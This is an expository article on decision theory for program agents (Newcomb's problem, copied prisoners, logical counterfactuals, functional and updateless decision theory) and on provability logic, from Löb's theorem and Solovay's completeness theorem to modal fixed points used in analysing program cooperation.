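# Decision theory for machine agents and its connections to mathematical logic

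## Decision problems for agents that are programs, and the logic they need

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among actions, given its beliefs and preferences. The subject goes back to Pascal and Bernoulli, and for most of its history the agents were people. An artificial agent is a program, so other programs can copy it, run it ahead of time to see what it will do, or read its source code and prove theorems about its output, and it can do the same to them. How well it does then depends partly on questions of mathematical logic, namely which statements about programs are true and which of them have proofs.

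The topic belongs to machine ethics, the study of how a machine should decide what to do and whether anyone can show that it decides acceptably. Two rather different kinds of work are called machine ethics.

One approach puts explicit moral rules into machines. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how much ethics they contain. A digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time merely has ethical effects. A cash machine that checks the balance before paying out has a safeguard in its design. An explicit ethical agent applies general principles to particular situations and resolves conflicts between them. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult human, also has consciousness and free will. Moor thought that builders should aim for explicit agents. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots are of this kind, and their rules can have unintended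 results. A law against letting humans come to harm through inaction might oblige robots to roam the world preventing accidents.

*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a design in this tradition. A supervising component uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition, to classify each action as obligatory, permissible or forbidden given the facts of the case. Its builders can also rank the rules, so that a duty to rescue someone from drowning outranks a duty not to push anyone off a bridge. But this control commits them to deontological moral theories, which judge acts by whether they conform to rules, whereas training on rewards would commit them to judging acts by their consequences.

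The other kind of work leaves the values open and asks which decision procedure an advanced agent should run. A machine with unobjectionable goals can still choose badly. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) posed the question in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI): given a description of an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences, which of the agent's available actions is best? They did not expect anyone to run the procedure that answers this. They compared it to chess, where nobody can build the full game tree, but a programmer who lacks the idea of one cannot say what a practical chess program approximates. They also did not think testing could replace this understanding. They cited an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to make an oscillator but instead found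 a solution that a simulated circuit board would never have revealed, which was to turn the board's tracks into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers.

### Newcomb's problem and the copied prisoner

Defining the best action as the one with the highest expected payoff requires working out what would happen after each action. Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, shows that "what would happen" can be interpreted in more than one way.

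An agent faces two boxes. A transparent one holds $1,000, and an opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or both boxes. A predictor with a good record has already predicted the choice, and it put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone. The agent knows all of this.

| | Forecast: one box | Forecast: both boxes |
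|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each column, so it is better whatever the forecast was. But an agent can instead weight each outcome by the probability of the forecast given its choice. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) use a predictor who is right 99% of the time. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. With these payoffs, taking one box has the higher average whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

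There is a version for programs that has no predictor. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) have a deterministic program play one round against an identical copy of itself, and both programs know they are identical. The payoffs below list the agent's first.

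| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the copy cooperates with probability p regardless of the agent's move. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so defecting is better by 1 for every value of p. Yet two runs of one deterministic program on the same input must produce the same move. The outcomes worth 0 and 3 therefore never occur, and the agent gets 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting. The same conflict arises with an imperfect copy. If the copy matches the agent's move 90% of the time, cooperating yields 1.8 on average and defecting yields 1.2.

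Allan Gibbard and William Harper in 1978, and David Lewis in 1979, pointed out that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each player, with the twin's move replacing the prediction. One-boxers end up richer, and defenders of taking both boxes standardly answer that the problem rewards irrationality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts. Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a variant in which both boxes are transparent. Taking both then guarantees an extra $1,000, and Schwarz calls it the rational choice, although most people who take both leave with $1,000 and most who take only one leave with a million. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor responds only to what the agent will choose, however the agent reasons, so any agent can collect the million by predictably taking one box. That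 seems a fair answer to the charge that the problem is rigged, but it doesn't establish that payoff is the measure of rationality, the premise Schwarz rejects.

Part of the dispute disappears for someone writing an agent's code. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal decision theorist can accept that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box before the prediction is made, while insisting that the act of taking one box is irrational. Writing a program amounts to installing a disposition, so a designer who finishes before the prediction has reason, on either view, to write a program that takes one box. The dispute remains if the prediction or the copying came first.

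### Asking what a program would have done

People can easily ask "what if I did otherwise?", but for a deterministic program the question is hard even to state. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares gives the example of a toy universe, a program a few lines long that runs an agent program and looks up its output in a table. Output One leads to a low outcome, Two to a medium one and Three to a high one. The agent has its own table, which wrongly lists Two as leading to the high outcome, so it returns Two and gets the medium outcome.

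Anyone reading the code will say that the agent should have returned Three. But the agent is a fixed program with no inputs, and it returns Two, so "the agent returns Three" is false in the same way that 2 + 2 = 5 is false. In classical logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. So "if the agent returns Three, the outcome is high" and "if the agent returns Three, the outcome is low" are both true.

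Conditional probability doesn't solve the problem. The probability of B given A is a ratio with the probability of A as its denominator, and a reasoner who understands the program gives "the agent returns Three" probability zero. Adding noise avoids dividing by zero, but Soares and Fallenstein describe a different problem it may cause. If an agent takes its best action only when a cosmic ray has hit its hardware, then taking that action is evidence that the agent is damaged, so the best action looks bad.

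A programmer might naturally replace the call to the agent with Three, which works in the toy universe because the call occurs only once. It fails when the agent faces a copy of itself, because changing only one program's output would mean that the same algorithm gives two answers on the same input. The change therefore has to be made in every copy, but it isn't clear what counts as a copy. Soares and Fallenstein ask about an opponent that runs the same algorithm in another programming language, or one that does the same thing 98% of the time.

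In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai put the question in a form that can be studied with logic. The agent is a program S with access to its own source code, and it must choose an output Y for an input X, the string of all its memories and sensory data. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y. The choice also affects whatever calls a program S′ that is logically equivalent to S, even if nobody who wrote S′ had heard of S. Whether two programs are equivalent is a mathematical question, and an agent may need a proof to answer it. A logical counterfactual is a statement of what would follow if a program gave an output that, as a matter of logic, it does not give. Soares and Fallenstein wrote in 2015 that no fully satisfactory formalisation of logical counterfactuals existed.

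### Four decision theories

The main decision theories differ in how they interpret "what would happen". Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given the action, and so picks the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory counts only what the action causes and holds everything else fixed. Updateless decision theory, which grew out of Dai's proposal, chooses a whole policy, a map from possible observations to actions, without first conditioning on what the agent has observed. It also counts all the logical consequences of the algorithm's output. Functional decision theory, as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, selects the output of the agent's own decision function that would lead to the best outcome, given that a copy or a predictor's model may compute the same function.

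Causal theory recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and defecting against a copy, while the other three recommend taking one box and cooperating. But evidential theory's reasoning leads to losses in other problems, such as an example from Soares and Fallenstein. A trading program thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who can predict the program perfectly finds out whether the scandal is real, and demands $100 million only if there is no scandal and the program will pay, or there is a scandal and the program will refuse. The program knows this scheme. When the demand arrives, paying is proof that there is no scandal and refusing is proof that there is one, so an evidential agent pays, to lose $100 million instead of $150 million. But paying has no influence on whether there is a scandal. On average, a program that pays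 loses $100.2 million, because it receives the demand whenever there is no scandal, while a program that refuses loses $0.6 million.

Causal decision theory handles that case correctly but fails in a similar one. The researcher can plant a virus that will cost the researcher and the program at least $150 million each unless the program wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The researcher will plant it only if confident that the program will pay. Once the virus is in place, a causal agent pays to avoid the larger loss, and the researcher, foreseeing this, plants it. A program whose policy is to refuse never faces the virus, which is the reason for choosing policies before looking at observations.

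Soares and Fallenstein argue that a causal agent capable of noticing such failures and rewriting itself would correct only some of them. Before anyone copies it, the agent can see that turning itself into a cooperator will earn 2 against its copy instead of 1, so it makes the change. After the copying, it sees no benefit, because its own rewrite has no causal effect on the other program. It also stays vulnerable to blackmail by someone who already holds its original source code, because it regards the prediction made from that code as beyond its influence. The agent therefore repairs itself only for problems in which the copying or prediction has yet to happen. If they are right, a designer can't leave the choice of decision theory to the machine.

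Functional decision theory avoids both kinds of blackmail by separating logical dependence from mere correlation. Yudkowsky and Soares picture two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, each adding 6288 and 1048. Neither affects the other, yet someone who sees 7336 on one display can be confident that the other shows it too. A predictor's model of an agent is related to the agent in the same way. In an imaginary world where a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and lung cancer, smoking and cancer are merely correlated, so a functional agent smokes if it likes smoking. Clear cases like these are easy to classify, but a general rule for distinguishing logical dependence from correlation would be an account of logical counterfactuals, which the theory presupposes.

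Logic already offers a precise account of proof. An agent that needs to know what follows from "S returns Y" can look for proofs. Other agents may be looking for proofs about it at the same time, so it helps to have a theory that allows reasoning about proofs as well as numbers.

### Arithmetic that can express facts about proofs

Peano Arithmetic (PA) is the standard first-order axiom system for the natural numbers. Under its axioms, zero is not the successor of any number, and different numbers have different successors. The axioms also define addition and multiplication by recursion and allow proof by induction for every property expressible in the language. PA can express facts about programs. The textbook chapter *The Unprovability of Consistency* relies on a basic theorem that even a much weaker arithmetic, called Q, can represent every computable function. If a program halts with output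 Two, PA proves an arithmetical sentence stating that it does.

Formulas of arithmetic can describe proofs once sentences and proofs are coded as numbers. One scheme assigns a number to each symbol of the language, then codes a string of symbols by raising successive primes to the symbols' numbers and multiplying the results, but any mechanical scheme will do. We write ⌜φ⌝ for the numeral that names the code of the sentence φ. A proof is a finite list of sentences, so it also has a code. Because proofs can be checked mechanically, there is a formula Prf(y, x) that holds when y codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x. For any two particular numbers, PA proves the formula if it holds of them and refutes it if it does not.

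The provability predicate is the formula "there is a y such that Prf(y, x)". The notation □φ abbreviates the sentence obtained by substituting ⌜φ⌝, the numeral for φ's code, for x. This is an ordinary sentence of arithmetic, which states that some number codes a proof of φ. It contains the numeral for φ's code but not φ itself, although the notation makes φ look like a part of it.

PA ⊢ φ means "PA proves φ". Nearly all the arguments that follow rely on three facts about □, called the derivability conditions. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays stated a version of them in a 1939 textbook, and Martin Löb later simplified it.

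- P1. If PA ⊢ φ, then PA ⊢ □φ.
- P2. PA ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- P3. PA ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

P1 holds because an actual proof of φ has a definite code n. PA can prove by calculation that n codes a proof of φ, and hence that some number does. For P2, a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ when ψ is added as the last line. This construction is simple enough that PA can prove it always works. P3 follows from carrying out the argument for P1 inside PA. George Boolos's *The Logic of Provability* (1993) gives the details, which take about a dozen pages.

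Self-reference requires one more tool, the diagonal lemma, which states that for every formula F(x) there is a sentence S such that PA ⊢ S ↔ F(⌜S⌝). S is in effect the statement that its own code has the property F. The construction resembles a program that prints its own source code. Let diag be the computable function that takes the code of a formula A(x) and returns the code of A(⌜A⌝), the formula with its own code substituted for the variable. Let D(x) be the formula F(diag(x)), and let S be D(⌜D⌝). Then S is equivalent to F(diag(⌜D⌝)), and diag(⌜D⌝) is the code of D(⌜D⌝), which is S.

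Kurt Gödel applied this in 1931 to the formula "x has no proof". The lemma yields a sentence G with PA ⊢ G ↔ ¬□G. Suppose PA proved G. By P1 it would also prove □G, and by the equivalence it would prove ¬□G, which is a contradiction. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove G. Now let ⊥ stand for a fixed absurdity such as 0 ≠ 0, so that ¬□⊥ expresses the consistency of PA. The argument just given is elementary, and PA can carry it out:

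PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → ¬□G.

If PA proved its own consistency, it would therefore prove ¬□G, and from that G. But PA cannot prove G if it is consistent. So PA, if consistent, does not prove ¬□⊥, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The same holds for any consistent theory whose axioms can be listed mechanically and that satisfies the three conditions.

A theory's proof of its own consistency would not show that the theory is consistent, since an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. The theorem matters more for what one theory can prove about another. If standard set theory cannot prove its own consistency, then PA cannot prove set theory's consistency either, because set theory proves everything that PA proves. A reasoner limited to a weaker theory of this sort therefore cannot prove that a stronger reasoner's theory is consistent.

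### Löb's theorem

In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether PA proves a sentence H that is equivalent in PA to its own provability (PA ⊢ H ↔ □H). Unlike with G, neither answer leads to an obvious contradiction. Löb settled the question in 1955 by proving that, for any sentence φ, if PA ⊢ □φ → φ, then PA ⊢ φ. Henkin's equivalence includes □H → H, so PA proves H.

The proof applies the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof, then φ" to get a sentence S equivalent to □S → φ. If line 8 is a theorem of PA, so is every other line below.

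1. S ↔ (□S → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. S → (□S → φ), which is one direction of line 1.
3. □(S → (□S → φ)), by P1 from line 2.
4. □S → □(□S → φ), by P2 from line 3.
5. □S → (□□S → □φ), by P2 applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
6. □S → □□S, by P3.
7. □S → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
8. □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. □S → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. S, because line 9 is the right-hand side of line 1.
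11. □S, by P1 from line 10.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

The pattern comes from Curry's paradox, which uses the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists". If we assume the sentence is true, then what it states holds, so Santa Claus exists. This proves the conditional, which is the sentence itself. The sentence is therefore true, and Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument replaces "true" with "provable". S follows automatically from "S is true" but not from "S is provable", so line 8 has to use the missing step as a hypothesis.

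The first seven lines do not use that hypothesis. With ⊥ in place of φ, the sentence S becomes Gödel's G, and line 7 becomes □G → □⊥, the contrapositive of the implication used to prove the second incompleteness theorem. Löb's theorem also gives that theorem directly, because ¬□⊥ is equivalent to □⊥ → ⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥. Bailitis has mechanised the proof of Löb's theorem in two proof assistants, programs that check every step of a proof. The Coq version is for first-order arithmetic and assumes the derivability conditions, while the Isabelle version is for a theory of finite sets.

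Most confusion about Löb's theorem comes from treating "PA proves φ" and "PA proves that φ is provable" as the same claim. A discussion attached to *Löb's Lemma*, a post offering an easier approach to the theorem, explains the difference through the symbols ⊢ and □. Mathematicians use ⊢ to state what PA proves, while □ is shorthand for a formula in PA's own language. So PA ⊢ φ means that PA proves φ, and PA ⊢ □φ means that PA proves a different sentence, one about codes of proofs.

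For PA, the two reports are true of the same sentences, because PA proves φ if and only if it proves □φ. P1 gives one direction. For the other, if PA proves □φ and is sound (it proves only true statements), then □φ is true, so φ has a proof. But this is reasoning about PA from outside, and PA cannot in general reproduce it. P1 does not let us infer □φ from φ when φ is merely assumed, which is why the proof above applies P1 only to lines that are already theorems. And by Löb's theorem, PA proves □φ → φ only if it proves φ.

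A consistent theory can prove that a statement is provable without proving the statement itself. If PA is consistent, one example is the theory formed by adding □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction, to PA as a new axiom. This theory is consistent, because otherwise PA would prove ¬□⊥, which Gödel's second theorem rules out. Yet it proves that some number codes a proof of 0 ≠ 0 in PA, while also proving, for each particular number, that it codes no such proof. Since the theory contains PA, it also proves that it is itself inconsistent. An agent that reasoned from these axioms would never derive a contradiction, but it would wrongly conclude that it could.

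Löb's theorem implies that PA, if consistent, cannot prove every instance of its own reflection principle, the scheme □φ → φ, which says that if φ is provable then φ is true. This is an obstacle for agents, because a machine that relies only on proofs can't use the principle to justify trusting a successor that uses the same proof system. The theorem is also useful for showing that PA proves φ, since it is enough to show that PA proves □φ → φ. That may be much easier when φ is about programs that act on the proofs they find.

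### How the research programme developed

Logicians knew all of this by 1955, but its use for decision problems is recent. Much of that work began outside universities, in online discussions such as the one that produced Dai's 2009 post and at MIRI workshops. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of similar agents, and found that Löb's theorem was an obstacle. They refined the work at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, with Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano, and at another in April 2013. That October, Yudkowsky presented early workshop results at MIT at the invitation of the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. According to the abstract, in the announcement *Cambridge Meetup*, the talk would cover programs that cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma when they know each other's source code. It would also cover how straightforward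 attempts at self-trust produce agents that trust weaker reasoners but not their own reasoning, and a way to avoid this. MIRI held its ninth workshop on logic, probability and reflection in November 2016, according to its list of *Research Workshops*.

Soares and Fallenstein's 2014 agenda turned these results into a list of named technical problems, including logical counterfactuals and the "Löbian obstacle" to trusting similar reasoners. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* accompanied it as a separate technical report, and an extended version followed in 2015. Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the objection that practical machines will reason with probabilities and seldom with formal proofs. They replied that engineers who need very high reliability, as for autopilot software, already use formal logic, and that several of the Gödelian difficulties reappear in early probabilistic logics.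 The first point is a reason to begin with proofs, but the second is far from enough to show that lessons from the logical models apply to practical agents.

In autumn 2015, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Andrew Critch ran a weekly seminar at UC Berkeley called "Provability, Decision Theory and Artificial Intelligence". According to its description, MIRI's *PDTAI* (2015), the seminar addressed how an agent should behave when it may encounter proofs about its own behaviour, or may build other agents to support or replace it, and how people should design agents for such situations.

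MIRI sorted the problems in its agenda by what an agent must be able to do. In September 2026 the mathematician Lionel Levine, in *Math for AI Safety*, sorted a wider set by branch of mathematics so that readers could find their own field. He matched probability with agency and world-models, algebra and representation theory with the features that neural networks learn, and analysis and geometry with training and generalisation. Logic and game theory come first, under the question of when AI agents cooperate. Levine presents Löb's theorem as the surprising reason two programs can cooperate without checking that they are copies, and ends with an open problem about how long the proofs have to be.

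## Provability logic and how it evaluates self-referring sentences

The proof of Löb's theorem used only the diagonal lemma, propositional reasoning and the derivability conditions P1, P2 and P3. Logicians therefore often ignore the arithmetic and treat □ as a logical symbol with its own rules. The resulting system is called provability logic, or GL, after Gödel and Löb. With GL, a short mechanical calculation can show whether a sentence that refers to its own provability is true, and whether PA proves it.

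### The axioms and what they mean for PA

GL's formulas consist of letters such as p and q, the constants ⊥ (absurdity) and ⊤ (truth, short for ¬⊥), the usual connectives and □. To turn a formula into a sentence of arithmetic, we choose an arithmetical sentence for each letter and read □ as "PA proves". The choice of sentences is called a realisation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* gives the following axioms and rules.

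- Every propositional tautology is an axiom. PA proves all of them, whatever sentences the letters stand for.
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B) is an axiom. This is condition P2.
- □(□A → A) → □A is an axiom. This is Löb's theorem, stated inside PA.
- From A and A → B, infer B. PA has the same rule.
- From A, infer □A. This is condition P1, and it applies only when A is already a theorem.

P3 is missing because it follows from the rest. Let B be A ∧ □A. Since B implies A, □B implies □A. So if A holds, □B implies A ∧ □A, which is B. This gives A → (□B → B), and adding boxes gives □A → □(□B → B). Löb's axiom then gives □A → □B. Since B implies □A, □B implies □□A, so we get □A → □□A, which is P3.

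Provability logic also lacks the reflection principle □A → A, because adding it would make ⊥ provable by Löb's theorem. The counterpart of this principle is standard in logics of knowledge, where whatever someone knows is true.

GL proves □◇A → □B for any A and B, where ◇A stands for ¬□¬A ("PA does not refute A"). This means that if PA proves of some sentence that PA does not refute it, then PA proves everything. An inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so a proof in PA that PA fails to refute one would give a proof in PA of PA's own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, PA has such a proof only if it is inconsistent. If PA is consistent, a program that relies on proofs in PA therefore can't establish, for any sentence, that an unlimited search for a PA proof of it will fail.

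Löb's axiom first appeared as a modal principle in Timothy Smiley's 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics, which did not cover arithmetic.

### Solovay's theorem

In 1976 Robert Solovay proved that these axioms are exactly the right ones for PA. Write f(A) for the arithmetical sentence that a realisation f makes out of the formula A. Then

GL ⊢ A if and only if PA ⊢ f(A) for every realisation f.

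Soundness, the left-to-right direction, follows from checking each axiom and rule. It lets a modal calculation replace reasoning in arithmetic. If p stands for "program S returns Two", anything GL proves about p can also be proved about S in PA, without writing out the codes of any proofs.

The converse, completeness, means that GL proves every general law of provability that its language can express. If GL does not prove A, then there is some realisation f for which PA does not prove f(A). PA may still prove the realisation of interest. For example, GL does not prove p, but p can stand for 2 + 2 = 4, which PA proves. But a formula without letters, such as ¬□⊥, has only one realisation, so GL proves the formula exactly when PA proves that realisation. The fixed-point theorem below reduces many self-referring sentences to formulas without letters.

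Solovay also proved that the formulas true under every realisation are those that follow from GL's theorems and all instances of □A → A, without the rule for adding boxes. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) checked both theorems in the proof assistant Lean. They knew of no earlier machine-checked proof of arithmetical completeness.

GL is also the provability logic of many theories other than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a theory needs only a modest amount of induction, a proof that 2ˣ exists for every x, and no false theorems of the form "some number passes this mechanical check". So a program that searches for proofs in a much stronger sound theory obeys the same modal laws as one that uses PA, and GL doesn't distinguish between those theories. The theory PA + □⊥ from the previous section fails the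 last requirement. When □ means provability in that theory, its logic is GL plus the axiom □⊥, by a general result that Saitou and Noguchi also mechanised.

### Kripke models

Deriving formulas from axioms is slow, and failing to find a derivation does not show that none exists. It is usually easier to use Kripke models, named after the philosopher Saul Kripke. A model for GL is a finite collection of worlds, each of which makes some letters true and the others false, along with a relation that specifies which worlds each world "sees". The relation must be transitive (if w sees v and v sees u, then w sees u) and irreflexive (no world sees itself). Connectives work as usual within each world, and □A is true at a world when A is true at every world it sees.

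Every boxed formula, including □⊥, is therefore true at a world with no accessible worlds. Such a world corresponds to a theory like PA + □⊥, which is consistent but false of the ordinary numbers, since □⊥ is false for them.

Löb's axiom holds in all these models. Suppose □(□A → A) is true at w but □A is false there. Then w sees a world where A is false. If that world sees another where A is false, move to it, and repeat. Since the model is finite and has no loops, this ends at a world v where A is false but which sees only worlds where A is true. So □A is true at v. By transitivity, w sees v, so □A → A is also true at v. Then A is true at v, which is a contradiction.

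Krister Segerberg, unaware that GL had anything to do with arithmetic, proved in 1971 that its theorems are exactly the formulas true at every world of every such model. Maggesi and Perini Brogi later checked this theorem by machine in *A formal proof of modal completeness for provability logic* (2021). The theorem means that a single model can show that GL does not prove a formula. For example, if one world sees two others, and p is true at one of them and false at the other, then □p ∨ □¬p is false at the first world, so GL does not prove it. By Solovay's theorem, there is a sentence of arithmetic for which PA does not prove the corresponding disjunction, and PA can neither prove nor refute that sentence.

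Solovay's proof represents trees of possible worlds in arithmetic. If GL does not prove A, there is a finite tree of worlds with A false at the root. Solovay used the diagonal lemma to define a computable function that starts just below the root and checks the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Whenever a number codes a PA proof that the function will not settle at some world visible from its current one, the function moves to that world. The translation f replaces each letter p with the sentence "the function settles at a world where p is true". If PA is sound, the function never moves, since otherwise PA would have proved a falsehood about the world where it finally settled. But PA cannot prove that the function does not settle at the root, where A is false, so PA does not prove f(A). Self-reference of this kind remained central to the known proofs until *Solovay's completeness without fixed points*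 (2017) introduced a different method.

### Solving for a self-referring sentence

The diagonal lemma supplies a sentence G equivalent to ¬□G without revealing what G amounts to. The fixed-point theorem fills this gap. Let A(p) be a modal formula in which p occurs only inside boxes. Then there is a formula H, containing no p and no letters that were not already in A, such that

GL ⊢ H ↔ A(H).

Any two formulas with this property are provably equivalent in GL. Kumasaka and Kurahashi (2026), in *Fixed points in abstract provability structures*, credit this uniqueness result to Bernardi. Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently proved in 1975 that H exists. Without the restriction to boxes, existence and uniqueness can both fail, since p ↔ ¬p has no solution and every sentence solves p ↔ p.

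Uniqueness holds in arithmetic too. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) shows that if PA proves both φ ↔ A(φ) and ψ ↔ A(ψ), it also proves φ ↔ ψ. If p is the only letter in A, then H has no letters, and every arithmetical sentence that satisfies the equation is equivalent in PA to H.

An equation of the form p ↔ □B(p) has the solution □B(⊤), which we get by replacing p with ⊤ inside the box. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (2026) explains this shortcut for a related family of logics. This shortcut solves three famous equations.

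- p ↔ □p is Henkin's equation. The solution is □⊤, which is a theorem, so p is equivalent to ⊤ and PA proves it, as Löb found.
- p ↔ □¬p defines a sentence equivalent to its own refutability. The solution is □¬⊤, which is □⊥, so the sentence amounts to "PA is inconsistent". It is false, but PA can't refute it without proving its own consistency.
- p ↔ ¬□p is Gödel's equation. Let q stand for □p. Then p is ¬q, which means that q ↔ □¬q, the equation just solved. So q is □⊥ and p is ¬□⊥. Gödel's sentence is therefore equivalent to the consistency of PA.

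Kumasaka and Kurahashi show that Löb's theorem alone does not guarantee these solutions in weaker settings. They study structures that keep only an ordering for derivability, operations for provability and refutability and, in some cases, conjunction. In one of these structures, an abstract form of Löb's theorem holds, but no element is equivalent to its own refutability, so the counterpart of p ↔ □¬p has no solution.

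### Evaluating a sentence level by level

*Fixed point theorem of provability logic* applies a more general method to Gödel's sentence, one that also works for several sentences that refer to one another. The method uses a chain of worlds at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on, where each world has access to exactly those at lower levels. A chain is enough because the truth value of a letterless formula at a world depends only on the length of the longest path leading away from that world.

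Since p occurs only inside boxes, its value at one level depends only on values at lower levels. We can therefore fill in a table of values starting at the lowest level.

1. At level 0, count every boxed formula as true, and compute p from its equation.
2. At the next level, count □A as true if A was true at every lower level, and compute p again.
3. Repeat until two successive levels give all the boxed formulas the same values. From then on nothing changes.

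The procedure always stops. Once A is false at some level, □A is false at every higher level, so each boxed formula changes value at most once. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses this to show that the behavior of programs defined by modal formulas eventually stops changing. With k boxed formulas, the values settle by level k.

For example, suppose there are two programs, Follower and Contrarian. Follower acts if and only if PA proves that Contrarian acts. Contrarian acts if and only if PA does not prove that Follower acts. Let q be the sentence "Follower acts" and p the sentence "Contrarian acts". The equations are q ↔ □p and p ↔ ¬□q, and combining them gives p ↔ ¬□□p.

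| Level | q, which is □p | □q | p, which is ¬□q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true |
| 3 | false | false | true |

At level 0 both boxed formulas are true, which makes q true and p false. At level 1, □p is false because p was false at level 0, but □q is still true because q was true there, so q becomes false and p stays false. At level 2, □q becomes false because q was false at level 1, so p becomes true. Level 3 repeats the values of level 2, and we can stop.

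The formula □⊥ is true only at level 0, □□⊥ only at levels 0 and 1, and in general ⊥ preceded by n boxes is true exactly at the levels below n. Comparing these with the columns shows that q is equivalent to □⊥ and p to ¬□□⊥.

The values the table settles on are the true ones. PA is sound, so □⊥, □□⊥ and all longer strings are false in ordinary arithmetic, just as they are at high enough levels. Contrarian therefore acts, although PA cannot prove that it does, and Follower does not act. Arbital's *Modal combat* works through the same pair and finds an equivalent formula for p, but mistakenly calls that formula false in arithmetic.

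### Adding consistency statements to PA

The table also shows how strong a theory has to be to prove each result. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom ¬□⊥, which states that PA is consistent. PA+2 adds to PA+1 the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, which is equivalent to ¬□□⊥. In general, Barasz and colleagues define PA+(n+1) as PA+n with the extra axiom that PA+n is consistent, written with n+1 boxes. If PA is sound, so are all these theories, and none of them proves its own consistency.

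PA+n proves a letterless sentence exactly when the sentence is true at level n and at every higher level. Henkin's sentence is true at all levels, so PA proves it. Gödel's sentence is true only from level 1 onwards, so PA+1 proves it but PA does not. PA+1 also proves that Follower does not act, but only PA+2 and higher prove that Contrarian acts.

An agent may need the extra strength of PA+1 to recognise that a proof search will fail. PA proves no statement of the form ¬□A. PA+1 proves ¬□A whenever PA refutes A, because a proof of A would then make PA inconsistent.

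Every letterless sentence has a truth value that stops changing at some level, so some PA+n proves or refutes it. This is not true of arithmetic sentences in general. Barasz and colleagues mention that no PA+n can prove or refute the sentence stating that all these theories together are consistent.

### How hard the calculations are

An algorithm can decide which formulas GL proves, although none can decide which sentences PA proves. GL is decidable because it is enough to search irreflexive, transitive trees of bounded depth for a world where the formula is false. Deciding whether GL proves a formula is PSPACE-complete, meaning that an algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the formula's length, and that every other problem solvable in polynomial memory reduces to it.

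Pakhomov (2013), in *On the complexity of the closed fragment of Japaridze's provability logic*, notes that deciding GL remains PSPACE-complete even for formulas with a single letter, but takes only polynomial time for letterless ones. A general formula with one letter may require trying many assignments of truth values to worlds, whereas a self-referring equation fixes the letter's value at each level. A table for k boxed formulas never needs more than k + 2 rows, including a last row to confirm that nothing changes.

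The general problem may not matter much in practice for research on agents. *A primer on provability logic* suggests that the formulas of interest may mostly be short. It also reports that a program by two of its authors was fast enough to verify the examples from Barasz and colleagues.

### What GL cannot express

GL cannot express the length of a proof. The formula □A is true if A has a proof of any length, while a real program has to stop searching at some point. Limiting the length of proofs can reverse the answer. Let K be a sentence equivalent to "K has no proof with a code below N", for some huge number N. If K had such a proof, it would be false, which the soundness of PA rules out. So K is true. PA can prove K by checking the finitely many codes below N, although it cannot prove Gödel's original sentence. But every proof of K has a code of at least N. Saitou and Noguchi mechanised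 this result and applied it to an N built by stacking exponents. With a billion exponents, the proof would be too long for anyone to write down or read.

They also mechanised Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem that adding an unprovable sentence as an axiom can shorten the proofs of some existing theorems by more than any computable function chosen in advance. Such questions belong to proof complexity and bounded arithmetic.

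GL also lacks probabilities. Each letter is either true or false at each world, so GL can't represent a reasoner who considers an unproved statement 90% likely. Representing one requires probability theory applied to logical sentences. In 2014, Barasz and colleagues listed replacing provability with probabilistic reasoning as an open problem. They expected agents that can randomise to face all the difficulties of bargaining, along with new ones.

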